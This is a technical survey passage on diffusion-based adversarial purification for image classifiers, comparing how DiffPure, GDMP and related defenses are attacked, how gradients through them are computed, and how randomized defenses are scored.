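Even with little noise, the purifier erases changes that would be unusual in ordinary pictures, such as fine speckle. At that level it keeps most of a change along a direction in which pictures already differ a lot, such as overall brightness. More noise erases more of the second kind of change, but the differences between a panda and a gibbon probably lie largely along the same directions, so the purifier also starts to erase the differences that identify the class. Real pictures are not normally distributed, and a real diffusion model may enlarge some changes, so the table shows only the general pattern.

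Li and colleagues measured the tradeoff on 512 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, using a purifier that denoised in five steps. They attacked it using PGD with 200 steps, 20 random draws per step and gradients through the whole purifier.

| Forward steps | t* | Noise (standard deviation) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 92.4% | 42.2% |
| 110 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 91.2% | 43.8% |
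| 120 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 91.0% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 89.8% | 47.9% |
| 140 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 89.5% | 48.4% |
| 150 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 87.9% | 49.0% |

Going from 100 to 150 steps raised robust accuracy by about 7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points. With 512 images, each robust accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

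Lee and Kim tested a wider range, from 30 to 300 forward steps. Clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose until 200 steps and then fell. At 200 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.58 and the image's pixel values are scaled to 81% of their original size.

Nie and colleagues had found that around 0.1, half as much, worked best for the same budget. (Their text gives 0.075 for the l-infinity budget and 0.1 for the l2 one, but their main results use these values the other way round. The values in the text must be swapped by mistake, because the same passage describes the l2 perturbations as the smallest.) The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Nie and colleagues used a weaker attack, which a little noise was enough to stop. A builder should therefore choose t* against the strongest attack available, using images that are not in the final test.

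The best noise level also depends on the images. Nie and colleagues used 0.15 for ImageNet and 0.4 or 0.5 for CelebA-HQ, a set of large face photographs, where the attack budget was larger, at 16/255. Neighbouring pixels in a large image are nearly the same, so the same noise per pixel destroys less of its content.

More computing time can recover some of the clean accuracy lost to a high t*. Lee and Kim purified each picture 40 times at 200 forward steps and combined the classifier's predictions, which raised clean accuracy by about 8 points and left robust accuracy about the same. Nie and colleagues also tried drawing t* at random from a small range around 0.1, but the changes in robust accuracy were within their measurement error.

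### Running cost and the choice of sampler

At t* = 0.1, DiffPure calls the diffusion network 100 times per image. Nie and colleagues measured its running time on an NVIDIA V100 GPU, processing one image at a time.

| Dataset and classifier | No purifier | t* = 0.05 | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.055 s | 5.12 s | 10.56 s | 15.36 s |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.062 s | 5.58 s | 11.13 s | 17.14 s |

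Processing the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one at a time, at 10.56 seconds each, would take about 29 hours, though batching would be faster. Nie and colleagues considered the method too slow for real-time use.

The time grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps, so the obvious remedy is to take fewer and larger ones. At any noise level, the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean picture:

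x̂ = ( x(t) − √(1 − α(t)) · predicted noise ) / √α(t)

One-step denoising stops there and returns x̂. A multi-step sampler adds noise back to x̂, to reach a slightly lower noise level than before, and repeats. The two common samplers differ in which noise they add back. DDPM, the original sampler, adds partly fresh noise, much like the reverse equation above. DDIM reuses the noise that the network has just predicted, so the forward step is the purifier's only source of randomness.

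Li and colleagues compared the two with 100 forward steps, under the same strong attack as before. They did not report robust accuracy for DDPM with one or two steps.

| Denoising steps | DDPM, clean | DDPM, robust | DDIM, clean | DDIM, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 45.8% | 93.5% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 41.0% | 92.2% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 31.3% | 92.4% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 29.1% | not given | 91.8% | 41.0% |
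| 1 | 17.6% | not given | 91.8% | 41.4% |

With DDIM, a single step did about as well as 100 and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. At the speed Nie and colleagues measured, using one step instead of 100 would cut the time per picture from about 10 seconds to about 0.1 seconds.

The collapse of DDPM is partly due to implementation. In the version that Lee and Kim describe, the last step adds no noise, so one-step DDPM is the same algorithm as one-step DDIM. Li and colleagues must have used another version, probably one that adds noise even at the last step. Anyone who shortens DDPM should check clean accuracy first.

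Nie and colleagues had reported a much larger benefit from random denoising. Under their attack, DiffPure scored 70.6% with the random reverse equation and 39.9% with a deterministic version, a gap they attributed to the deterministic version's lack of randomness. In Li and colleagues' test, random denoising was ahead by less than 5 points at 100 steps, which suggests that most of the original gap arose because the attack worked poorly against random steps. *Purify++* (2023) tunes the amount of randomness, along with the diffusion model and the method for simulating the reverse process.

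### Steering back toward the input

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, tried to escape the tradeoff by steering. Their method, GDMP, adds noise as DiffPure does, but pulls each denoising step toward the submitted picture. It shifts the average of the next picture from the model's usual μ to

μ − s · Σ · ∇D( x(t), x_adv(t) )

where x_adv(t) is the submitted picture noised to the same level, D is a distance between pictures, Σ is the variance of the step and s sets the strength of the pull. For D they used either the mean squared error or the negative of SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures look. They reasoned that the submitted picture is close to the clean one, so staying near it preserves the content and allows more noise. But it is also the picture that carries the perturbation, and Wang and colleagues warned that too strong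 a pull preserves the attack as well.

GDMP also purifies in several rounds, so that a later round can remove what an earlier one left. In the main CIFAR-10 setting, it runs four rounds, each with 36 forward and 36 denoising steps. Each round adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.13. Wang and colleagues found four such rounds better than one with a lot of noise, though accuracy fell again when they used too many rounds.

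GDMP's reported accuracy under PGD was 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and 70.94% on ImageNet. According to Lee and Kim, guidance helped against attackers who ignored the purifier. GDMP's settings also changed with the attack, although a real defender has to choose them before knowing which attack will come. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports four rounds of 36 steps against PGD, but two rounds of 50 against BPDA with EOT.

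Lee and Kim tested guidance against PGD with approximate gradients through the purifier, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| GDMP guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, just as less noise would. Tests with BPDA did not show the drop in robust accuracy, so a builder who relied on them would have picked SSIM guidance, the weakest of the three settings. Researchers have since kept looking for better guidance. MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, uses distances based on the sum of absolute differences, according to *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024).

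### What Nie and colleagues claimed for DiffPure

Nie and colleagues ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for random defenses, with 20 draws per gradient, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. The last column shows the best adversarially trained network in their comparison that had the same architecture and used no extra training data.

| Dataset and classifier | Budget | t* | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Adversarial training |
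|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 0.1 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 0.1 | 90.1% | 71.3% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | l2, 0.5 | 0.075 | 91.0% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | l2, 0.5 | 0.075 | 92.7% | 80.6% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | l-infinity, 4/255 | 0.15 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 37.9% |
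| ImageNet, DeiT-S | l-infinity, 4/255 | 0.15 | 73.6% | 43.2% | 35.5% |

The robust figures come from 512 randomly chosen test pictures because attacking the purifier takes so long. This sample was slightly easier than the full test set. Of the 11 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Nie and colleagues rechecked at 8/255, 10 scored higher on the sample, by about 1 point on average. The comparison between the columns is still fair, since they measured nearly all of the networks on the same pictures.

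The DiffPure paper also claimed an advantage against attacks that a defender had not prepared for. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training against l-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255 gave 49.0% accuracy under those attacks, 19.2% under l2 attacks with a budget of 1, and 4.8% under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. DiffPure, with t* set to 0.125 for all three attacks, gave 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%.

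The paper's own checks did not reveal the problem. With WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 85.4% under Square Attack and 89.6% on examples made against the classifier alone. Both are above the 70.6% under the white-box attack, as they should be. But random noise hampers Square Attack, as it did SPSA against ADP, so its failure was weak evidence of robustness. Lee and Kim later reduced the 70.6% to 46.8% by changing the attack and how it computed the gradient.

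## Computing the gradient through a diffusion purifier

Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy for DiffPure, but their attack only approximated the purifier's gradient. Several groups have since attacked DiffPure with more accurate gradients. In the best of these tests, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is between 43% and 48%, scored on one run per image. Computing the gradient accurately takes a lot of memory, and the groups got around this in different ways.

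### Why the memory runs out

Ordinary backpropagation through DiffPure stores every layer's inputs for all 100 network calls until the backward pass has used them. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps and to the number of random draws that the attacker processes at once. Blau and colleagues attacked their own purifier this way with 14 steps. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* that the same approach could not handle 30 steps with batches of 16 images.

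One denoising step of size h changes the picture slightly, and its Jacobian is

J(t) = (1 + ½β(t)h) · I + β(t)h · ∂s/∂x

where I is the identity matrix and ∂s/∂x describes how the score changes with the picture. The gradient for the submitted picture is the classifier's gradient at the purified picture, multiplied by the transposed Jacobians of all 100 steps in turn and then by √α(t*) for the initial noising. Computing J(t) requires the exact picture x(t) that the network received at that step. It does not require the fresh noise z, because the step only adds z to the result.

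### BPDA and the adjoint method

The identity form of BPDA replaces the whole product of Jacobians with the identity matrix, which takes no memory. As with long Langevin walks, the attacker then can't tell from the gradient which changes the purifier erases. Under BPDA, DiffPure kept 81.5% accuracy in tests by Lee and Kim, 81.4% in tests by Li and colleagues, and 80.4% in tests by Du and colleagues.

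Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, from work on differential equations. It adds a second equation that describes how the gradient changes over time along with the picture. The attacker starts from the purified picture and the classifier's gradient there, and solves both equations together back up to t*. The solver recomputes the picture as it goes, so it stores no intermediate values from the network.

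Running the purifier's equation backward would give the exact gradient if the steps were infinitely small. With real steps, the solver does not retrace the original path. Suppose a purifier multiplies some quantity by 0.9 at each step. Each backward step adds 10% of the current value, so a step and its reversal together leave 99% of the quantity. After 100 steps, the solver recovers only 37% of the starting value. A real purifier shrinks most quantities less regularly, but the same kind of error occurs, so the solver evaluates the score network at pictures that the purifier never produced.

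Lee and Kim attribute the adjoint method's misleading results to its dependence on a numerical solver. When they tested SODEF with AutoAttack using adjoint gradients, its accuracy was 57.8%, above the 53.7% of the network it protects. Direct backpropagation showed that SODEF makes the network less robust.

The adjoint method may not save time either. Du and colleagues measured 23 minutes per image with it and 18 minutes with exact gradients on the same hardware, though larger batches would narrow the gap.

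### A shorter purifier as a surrogate

A diffusion model can also denoise in fewer, larger steps, so Lee and Kim built a shortened purifier, called a surrogate, whose whole computation fits in memory. If the real purifier takes 100 steps of 0.001, the surrogate might take 10 steps of 0.01. The attacker adds noise to the picture up to level t*, denoises it with the surrogate, classifies the result and uses ordinary backpropagation through all of these steps. Only the finished adversarial example goes through the real purifier.

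Attacking through a shortened purifier breaks the rule that the real cleaner should stay in the forward pass. But unlike the smooth stand-in for thermometer encoding, a shortened purifier still gives the classifier ordinary-looking inputs. It also uses the same diffusion network, so examples that fool it usually fool the full version too. Using fewer steps makes the gradient less random. Du and colleagues found that the surrogate attack took about 4 minutes per picture, less than a quarter of the time for exact gradients.

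### Checkpointing

Checkpointing, the method that Du and colleagues used on the energy-based purifier, computes the exact gradient by trading time for memory. On a diffusion purifier it works as follows:

1. Noise the submitted picture to t* and run all the denoising steps without recording the network's intermediate values. Save each picture x(t) and the noise z drawn at that step.
2. Classify the purified picture, compute the loss and backpropagate through the classifier to get the gradient at the purified picture.
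3. Load the saved picture and noise for the last denoising step. Rerun that single step, this time recording the intermediate values.
4. Backpropagate the current gradient through this step, which applies the chain rule once, and discard the recorded values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier denoising step until the gradient reaches x(t*).
6. Multiply by √α(t*) to get the gradient for the submitted picture.

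The computer holds the intermediate values of one network call at a time instead of 100. The saved pictures and noise take little memory, about 2.5 megabytes per draw for 100 steps on CIFAR-10, or about 50 megabytes for 20 draws.

Running time is a bigger problem. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step calls the diffusion network 200,000 times per picture on the forward passes. The attack then makes another 200,000 calls to recompute the diffusion steps, with a backward pass for each. Du and colleagues needed nine days for each DiffPure experiment on 510 pictures.

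Kang and colleagues had described the same idea as a "segment-wise forwarding-backwarding algorithm", where each segment is one step of the process. They presented it as the first use of memory-efficient backpropagation against diffusion purifiers, and ran it on purifiers of up to 1,000 steps with almost constant memory use.

Du and colleagues dispute that DiffAttack computes a full gradient. They report that its code still relies on the adjoint method for the continuous purifier that DiffPure uses, which would explain a weaker attack. Their criticism of the code for discrete purifiers is less convincing. The fragment they print multiplies the noised image by the incoming gradient, sums the products and differentiates the result, which is a standard way to apply the chain rule exactly.

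### Faults in checkpointed gradients

Checkpointing is exact only if the rebuilt steps match the original ones. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, inspected earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers and found several ways in which they fail to match. They built a gradient module, DiffGrad, that fixes these faults:

- Mismatched time steps. The widely used solver library torchsde converts the starting time into its own number format. Code that rebuilds the steps with ordinary numbers then calls the network at slightly different times, and the rounding errors add up. The error in the gradient was above 90% of the correct gradient's length from t* = 0.03 and reached 100% at DiffPure's setting of 0.1.
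- Noise not reused. This barely matters for DiffPure, because the added noise drops out of the Jacobian. It can matter for guided purifiers, whose guidance may depend on the noise.
- Missing guidance gradients. In GDMP, the submitted picture affects the output both as the starting point and as the guide at every step. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to compute second derivatives, which standard software leaves out unless told otherwise. With 36 steps, the error was more than 10,000 times the length of the correct gradient.
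- Too few EOT samples. Earlier attacks averaged 10 to 20 draws per step. The average kept getting more stable up to about 64 draws.
- A mismatched surrogate. DiffHammer, another attack on diffusion purifiers, saved pictures from the fine-grained process but backpropagated through steps twice as long, so it applied gradients at the wrong points.

Omitting the guidance gradients matters most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as a guide, so an attack that ignores the guidance gets no useful gradient. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradients, MimicDiffusion's accuracy fell from the claimed 92.67% to 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 runs.

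The error measurements are harder to interpret. Each comes from a single CIFAR-10 picture and compares the lengths of vectors, while PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. An error 10,000 times the length of the correct gradient means that the faulty gradient was far too long, which is harmless if its signs are right. Kassis and colleagues describe the gradient from mismatched times, which had a 100% error, as nearly orthogonal to the true one. But an orthogonal gradient of the correct length would give an error of 141%, and a gradient of almost zero length in any direction would give 100%. The share of pixel values where the gradient had the wrong sign would have been more informative.

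A builder can test a checkpointed gradient by comparing it with ordinary backpropagation on a purifier short enough to fit in memory. Du and colleagues report agreement to within about one part in a million. A short test can miss the time mismatch, whose effect grows with the number of steps, so it also helps to record the times at which the network runs on both passes and confirm that they are identical.

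### Results scored on one run

All results in the table are for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, with each finished adversarial example purified once. The steps, draws and pictures listed for Lee and Kim are the general settings of their PGD experiments. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD.

| Defense and classifier | Attack | Gradient | Steps | EOT samples | Pictures | Robust accuracy | Tested by |
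|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | Adjoint | 200 | 20 | 512 | 74.38% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | Surrogate | preset | preset | 512 | 63.60% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | 512 | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure, probably WideResNet-70-16 | PGD | Checkpointed | 200 | 20 | 512 | 45.83% | Li and colleagues |
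| DiffPure, WideResNet (28-10 or 70-16) | AutoAttack | Checkpointed, DiffGrad | 10 | up to 128 | 256 | 48.05% | Kassis and colleagues |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | APGD | Checkpointed | 100 | 20 | 510 | 45.69% | Du and colleagues |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | Checkpointed | 100 | 20 | 510 | 43.53% | Du and colleagues |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | DiffAttack | DiffAttack's own code | 100 | 20 | 510 | 55.49% | Du and colleagues |
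| GDMP, WideResNet-28-10 | BPDA | Identity | 200 | 20 | 512 | 75.59% | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | 512 | 24.06% | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP, WideResNet (28-10 or 70-16) | AutoAttack | Checkpointed, DiffGrad | 10 | up to 128 | 256 | 19.53% | Kassis and colleagues |

Li and colleagues use Nie and colleagues' 71.29% as their baseline. That is the figure for WideResNet-70-16, so they probably attacked the same classifier.

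The sampling error is about 2 points for 512 images and about 3 for 256, so the surrogate and checkpointed results for DiffPure are hard to tell apart, except for the AutoAttack run at 63.60%. Because these results come from separate implementations, a single bug is unlikely to explain the low accuracy.

### Which gaps come from the gradient

Lee and Kim tested DiffPure under PGD and changed only how the gradient was computed. Switching from the adjoint method to the surrogate lowered accuracy by 27.5 points, from 74.38% to 46.84%. For GDMP, switching from the identity approximation to the surrogate lowered accuracy by 51.5 points.

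Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of attack. When both attacks used surrogate gradients, accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT, a difference of about 17 points. At the smaller l2 budget of 0.5, the difference was only about 2 points (81.70% and 79.45%).

With adjoint gradients, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, leaving 70.6% accuracy in Nie and colleagues' own test compared with 74.4% under PGD. Under AutoAttack, switching from the adjoint to the surrogate lowered accuracy by only 7 points. A careful evaluator who started from Nie and colleagues' setup and changed only the attack or only the gradient method would therefore have found little or no drop in accuracy, and might have concluded that the original result was sound.

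AutoAttack's weakness here probably comes from how it was run, not from its step-size rule. Du and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy with APGD as with PGD when both used exact gradients and 20 draws per step. Kassis and colleagues reached 48.05% with AutoAttack in only 10 steps.

Moving from the surrogate to exact gradients gains much less. Li and colleagues list 51.13% accuracy under Lee and Kim's method and 45.83% under their own, a difference of about 5 points. When they doubled the attack steps to 400, or the draws to 40, accuracy stayed within half a point. Kassis and colleagues showed that gradients from 20 draws are noisy, but the noise seems to average out over 200 steps.

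Du and colleagues report a larger advantage over the surrogate, of about 8 points, but their comparison isn't fair. Their surrogate run had 50.39% accuracy under attack and only 80.00% clean accuracy, compared with about 89% clean accuracy for the full purifier. They attribute the low clean accuracy to the surrogate's denoising steps, which suggests that they also scored the shortened purifier instead of the real one.

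Their rerun of the adjoint attack has a different problem. It left 88.33% accuracy, far above the 70.6% and 74.4% that others measured. They report a sample of 100 images, but 88.33% is not a possible share of 100. It equals 53 out of 60, and they used a 60-image test set elsewhere. On that set, three runs of the same exact-gradient attack left accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%, so chance alone can move such a figure by 10 points.

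Kassis and colleagues compare their 48.05% with the 62.11% reported by Liu and colleagues, who had also tried to compute the full gradient, and attribute the gap to faults in the earlier gradients. Those faults may well explain most of it, but the two tests could also differ in their images and number of draws. For GDMP, Kassis and colleagues improved on the surrogate by 5 points, which suggests that the missing guidance gradients weakened the earlier attack only slightly, even though the error looked large on one image.

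Better gradients also lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy on ImageNet, at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Du and colleagues ran PGD with checkpointed gradients on 100 images, using 50 steps and 20 draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 24% with a ResNet-50 and 33% with a WideResNet-50-2, compared with the 40.9% and 44.4% that Nie and colleagues had reported. The two groups used different images, but this is unlikely to explain the gap because Du and colleagues' images were easier, with a clean ResNet-50 accuracy of 75% compared with 67.8% in the original test. With only 100 images, the standard error is between 4 and 5 points.

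### DiffAttack's extra loss

DiffAttack also changes what the attack maximizes. Kang and colleagues argued that the classifier's gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back through thousands of layers. They therefore added a second loss at intermediate steps, closer to the input:

maximize L_classifier + λ · L_dev, where L_dev is the average over t of w(t) · d( x(t), x′(t) )

Here x(t) is the picture at time t as the purifier adds noise, x′(t) is the picture at the same time as it removes noise, d is a distance, and w(t) and λ are weights. With the second loss, the attacker pushes the denoising path away from the noising path, so that the purifier reconstructs the picture badly. Applying this loss at times spread evenly over the whole process worked better than applying it only near the start or only near the end.

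A theorem supports this idea by showing that the distance between the distributions of x(t) and x′(t) cannot exceed a quantity that grows with the score network's error. If the attack makes that distance large enough, the network must be estimating the score badly. The theorem doesn't guarantee misclassification, since the classifier can still label a badly reconstructed panda correctly, so the attack keeps the classifier's loss as well.

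In Kang and colleagues' tests, DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% with WideResNet-28-10 and from 71.29% to 45.31% with WideResNet-70-16. Against a purifier built on a discrete diffusion model, it lowered the accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 from 75.00% to 54.69%. All six of their DiffPure figures on CIFAR-10 are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they come from 64 or 128 images and have sampling errors of 4 to 6 percentage points.

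The baselines in these comparisons were the adjoint method for DiffPure and BPDA for the discrete purifier. DiffAttack differed from BPDA in both gradient and loss, so the 20-point drop can't be attributed to the loss alone. Lee and Kim reached 46.84% on DiffPure with the same classifier and no extra loss, almost exactly DiffAttack's figure.

Du and colleagues found DiffAttack 10 points weaker than their own attack on DiffPure, and 24 points weaker on the discrete purifier, where accuracy was 64.70% under DiffAttack and 40.20% under theirs. They ran DiffAttack's own code, so this comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the gradient. They also changed the scoring by purifying the saved adversarial examples again and classifying the results. Accuracy is lower when a picture counts as broken the first time it is misclassified during the attack. This difference may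 explain why they measured 55.49% accuracy under DiffAttack, while the original paper reported 46.88%.

Only Kassis and colleagues compared DiffAttack with the standard attack while computing the gradient the same way for both, with the DiffGrad module. They measured accuracy under a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks did equally well against DiffPure, while against GDMP, DiffAttack led to 6 more misclassified pictures out of 256. On ImageNet, with the DeiT-S classifier, DiffAttack led to 24 fewer misclassified pictures out of 256.

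The extra loss most likely makes up for a bad gradient. When the classifier's gradient is wrong by the time it reaches the input, a loss at an intermediate step still gives the attacker a usable direction. With an exact gradient, the classifier's loss already gives a direction that steers the purifier toward a wrong label, and the second loss uses some of the attack's limited budget on a different goal. Kang and colleagues warned that a large λ can confuse the direction toward the class boundary.

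The success of exact gradients also weakens the argument that the gradient vanishes. Each denoising step changes the picture only a little, so for most steps J(t) is close to the identity matrix, and the product of many such matrices need not vanish. The product does shrink along directions in which the purifier erases changes, but a small gradient is correct there because an attacker gains little by changing the input in those directions.

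Kassis and colleagues prove that following the average gradient through the purifier changes the distribution of purified images in the attacker's favour, so the attack works on the score network as well as the classifier. They take this to mean that additions such as DiffAttack's are unnecessary. The theorem holds for any random cleaner that an attacker can differentiate, but it doesn't rule out an additional loss that speeds up the search. The evidence against DiffAttack's loss is the experiment with matched gradients.

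## Scoring a defense whose answer changes from run to run

DiffPure draws fresh noise each time it runs, so it can classify an adversarial example correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The CIFAR-10 results in the previous section come from purifying each finished adversarial example once. Other evaluators run the defense ten, twenty or fifty times on the same picture and combine the answers. When the attack uses exact or nearly exact gradients, their figures for DiffPure range from about 10% to 49%.

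### Four scores

Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if run i misclassifies attacked picture j, and 0 if it gets the picture right. With S pictures and N runs per picture, the scores are:

single-run accuracy = 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ A₁ⱼ

average accuracy = 1 − (1/(S·N)) · Σⱼ Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

worst-of-N accuracy = 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ

majority-vote accuracy = (1/S) · (number of pictures whose most common label over N runs is correct)

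Suppose the pipeline misclassifies an attacked image in 10% of runs, independently each time. A single run is correct 90% of the time, but ten runs are all correct only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A majority vote over 11 runs is wrong only if at least six of them are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000.

| Share of runs that misread the picture | One run is right | Ten runs are all right | A majority of 11 runs is right |
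|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 99.97% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.6% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 25% |

Voting helps when fewer than half of the runs misread the picture and hurts when more than half do.

Very different defenses can have the same single-run accuracy. One defense might always classify the same 60% of the attacked pictures correctly and always misclassify the rest. Another might misclassify each picture 40% of the time. Both score 60% on a single run. The first also scores 60% on the worst of ten runs and on a majority vote of 11, but the second scores 0.6% and 75%, respectively.

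Over several hundred pictures, single-run evaluation gives an unbiased estimate of the accuracy that an attacker with one try will face, so Kassis and colleagues go too far in calling it statistically invalid for a random defense. Average accuracy estimates the same quantity with less noise. Each of the S pictures can lower the average by at most 1/S, the same as in the other scores, which weakens their objection that a few fragile pictures can dominate it.

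### Which score fits which deployment

The single-run or average score is the right one if an attacker gets one try, and the worst-of-ten score is right if a login system locks the account after ten failures. Spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, as Kassis and colleagues point out, so an attacker can resubmit a picture without limit. Any picture with a misread rate above zero then eventually gets through.

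Majority voting suits a server with enough computing power for many runs per picture. At the speed Nie and colleagues measured, ten runs of DiffPure take more than 100 seconds for one CIFAR-10 picture, though batching would shorten this. The vote can also still give different answers when the same picture is resubmitted. If 40% of runs misclassify a picture, a majority vote over 11 runs is wrong about 25% of the time, and the picture is classified correctly in all of ten submissions only about 6% of the time.

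*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* calls this advantage the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. It compares a random classifier, which draws new noise for every query, with a fixed one that draws its noise once and reuses it. On the first submission, the two are equally accurate on average. If the random classifier labels a picture correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ, while the fixed classifier repeats its first answer. The attacker needs only the predicted label, not gradients or weights.

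The paper tested this on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. It classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and grouped them into votes of different sizes. As the number of tries grew, the random version's score fell below the fixed-noise version's at every vote size, including the 100 copies per vote used in the original defense.

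Reusing the noise stops an attacker from gaining by resubmitting the same picture, but it makes the defense weaker against anyone who learns the noise. In the same paper, DiffPure scored 67% with one fixed noise pattern under AutoAttack's version of PGD, 83% when alternating between two patterns, and 88% with the original random noise. Later attacks brought the random version below 50%, so this attack was weak and the figures show only that fixing the noise weakens the defense.

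### DiffHammer's attack on a subset of runs

EOT assumes that one perturbation can fool most of a defense's runs. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that diffusion purifiers violate this assumption. If raising a pixel fools half of the runs and lowering it fools the other half, the average gradient for that pixel is zero, and the attack doesn't move it. The paper calls this the gradient dilemma. It proves that in an idealized case with two groups of runs whose best perturbations are far apart, EOT does worse than attacking either group alone.

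An attack's success rate depends on how the runs are scored. An attack that fools only half of the runs succeeds on 99.9% of pictures under worst-of-ten scoring, where one fooled run is enough, but on only about half of them under a majority vote.

DiffHammer therefore looks for the largest group of runs that a single perturbation can fool, and concentrates on it. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

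1. Purify the current picture ten times and classify each copy. For copy i, record the classifier's loss Lᵢ and its gradient gᵢ at the purified copy, which takes little compute because it doesn't go through the purifier.
2. Find one shift Δ that would fool as many copies as possible, and give each copy a weight qᵢ = σ(Lᵢ + Δᵀgᵢ), where σ turns a loss into a probability.
3. Average the gradients with these weights, so that copies outside the vulnerable group count for little.
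4. Backpropagate this average through only one of the ten purifications, chosen as the most representative. Wang and colleagues call this gradient grafting. It assumes that the ten purifications have similar Jacobians.
5. Blend the result with the previous step's gradient and pass it to an ordinary attack such as PGD.

The ten runs in step 1 also test the picture from the previous step ten times, so the evaluation needs no extra computation.

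Wang and colleagues scored each attack by both average and worst-of-ten accuracy. These are their results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget of 4/255:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Worst-of-ten accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA | 76.27% | 40.82% |
| DiffAttack or AutoAttack | 71.52% | 40.04% |
| PGD | 69.80% | 41.02% |
| DiffHammer | 66.62% | 35.16% |

Changing the score moves every result under attack by 29 to 35 points, while the choice of attack moves the average by about 10 points at most. Even without an attack, scoring over ten tries lowers accuracy by 14 points. DiffHammer is the strongest attack in both columns and the fastest. Measured by average accuracy, it took 26 steps to reach 90% of the best performance, compared with 125 for PGD.

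At 8/255, between 32.6% and 46.3% of pictures, depending on the purifier, were misread in some of the ten runs but not all. For DiffPure, one run put the attack's success rate at 41.7% and ten runs put it at 59.6%. (The paper labels these figures as robustness, but it also says that one run overestimates robustness, so they must be success rates.)

Wang and colleagues also prove that an unbiased estimate of a picture's robustness over M tries needs at least M runs. After a single run, the natural guess is that the model will always give the answer it just gave, right or wrong. For the picture with a 10% misread rate, that guess is "always right" 90% of the time, but the true chance of ten right answers in ten tries is 35%.

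### DiffBreak's results with ten runs

Kassis and colleagues repeated these tests with exact gradients from their DiffGrad module. They used 256 CIFAR-10 images, a WideResNet-70-16 classifier, a perturbation limit of 8/255, 100 attack steps and ten runs per evaluation. The third column lists the results they quote from Wang and colleagues, whose standard attack was PGD, while Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack.

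| Purifier | Attack | Worst-of-ten, as first reported | Worst-of-ten, DiffGrad | Majority of ten, DiffGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Standard, exact gradient | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | Standard, exact gradient | 31.05% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.7% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
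| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

With BPDA in place of the exact gradient, DiffPure scored 32.81% under worst-of-ten and 72.27% by majority.

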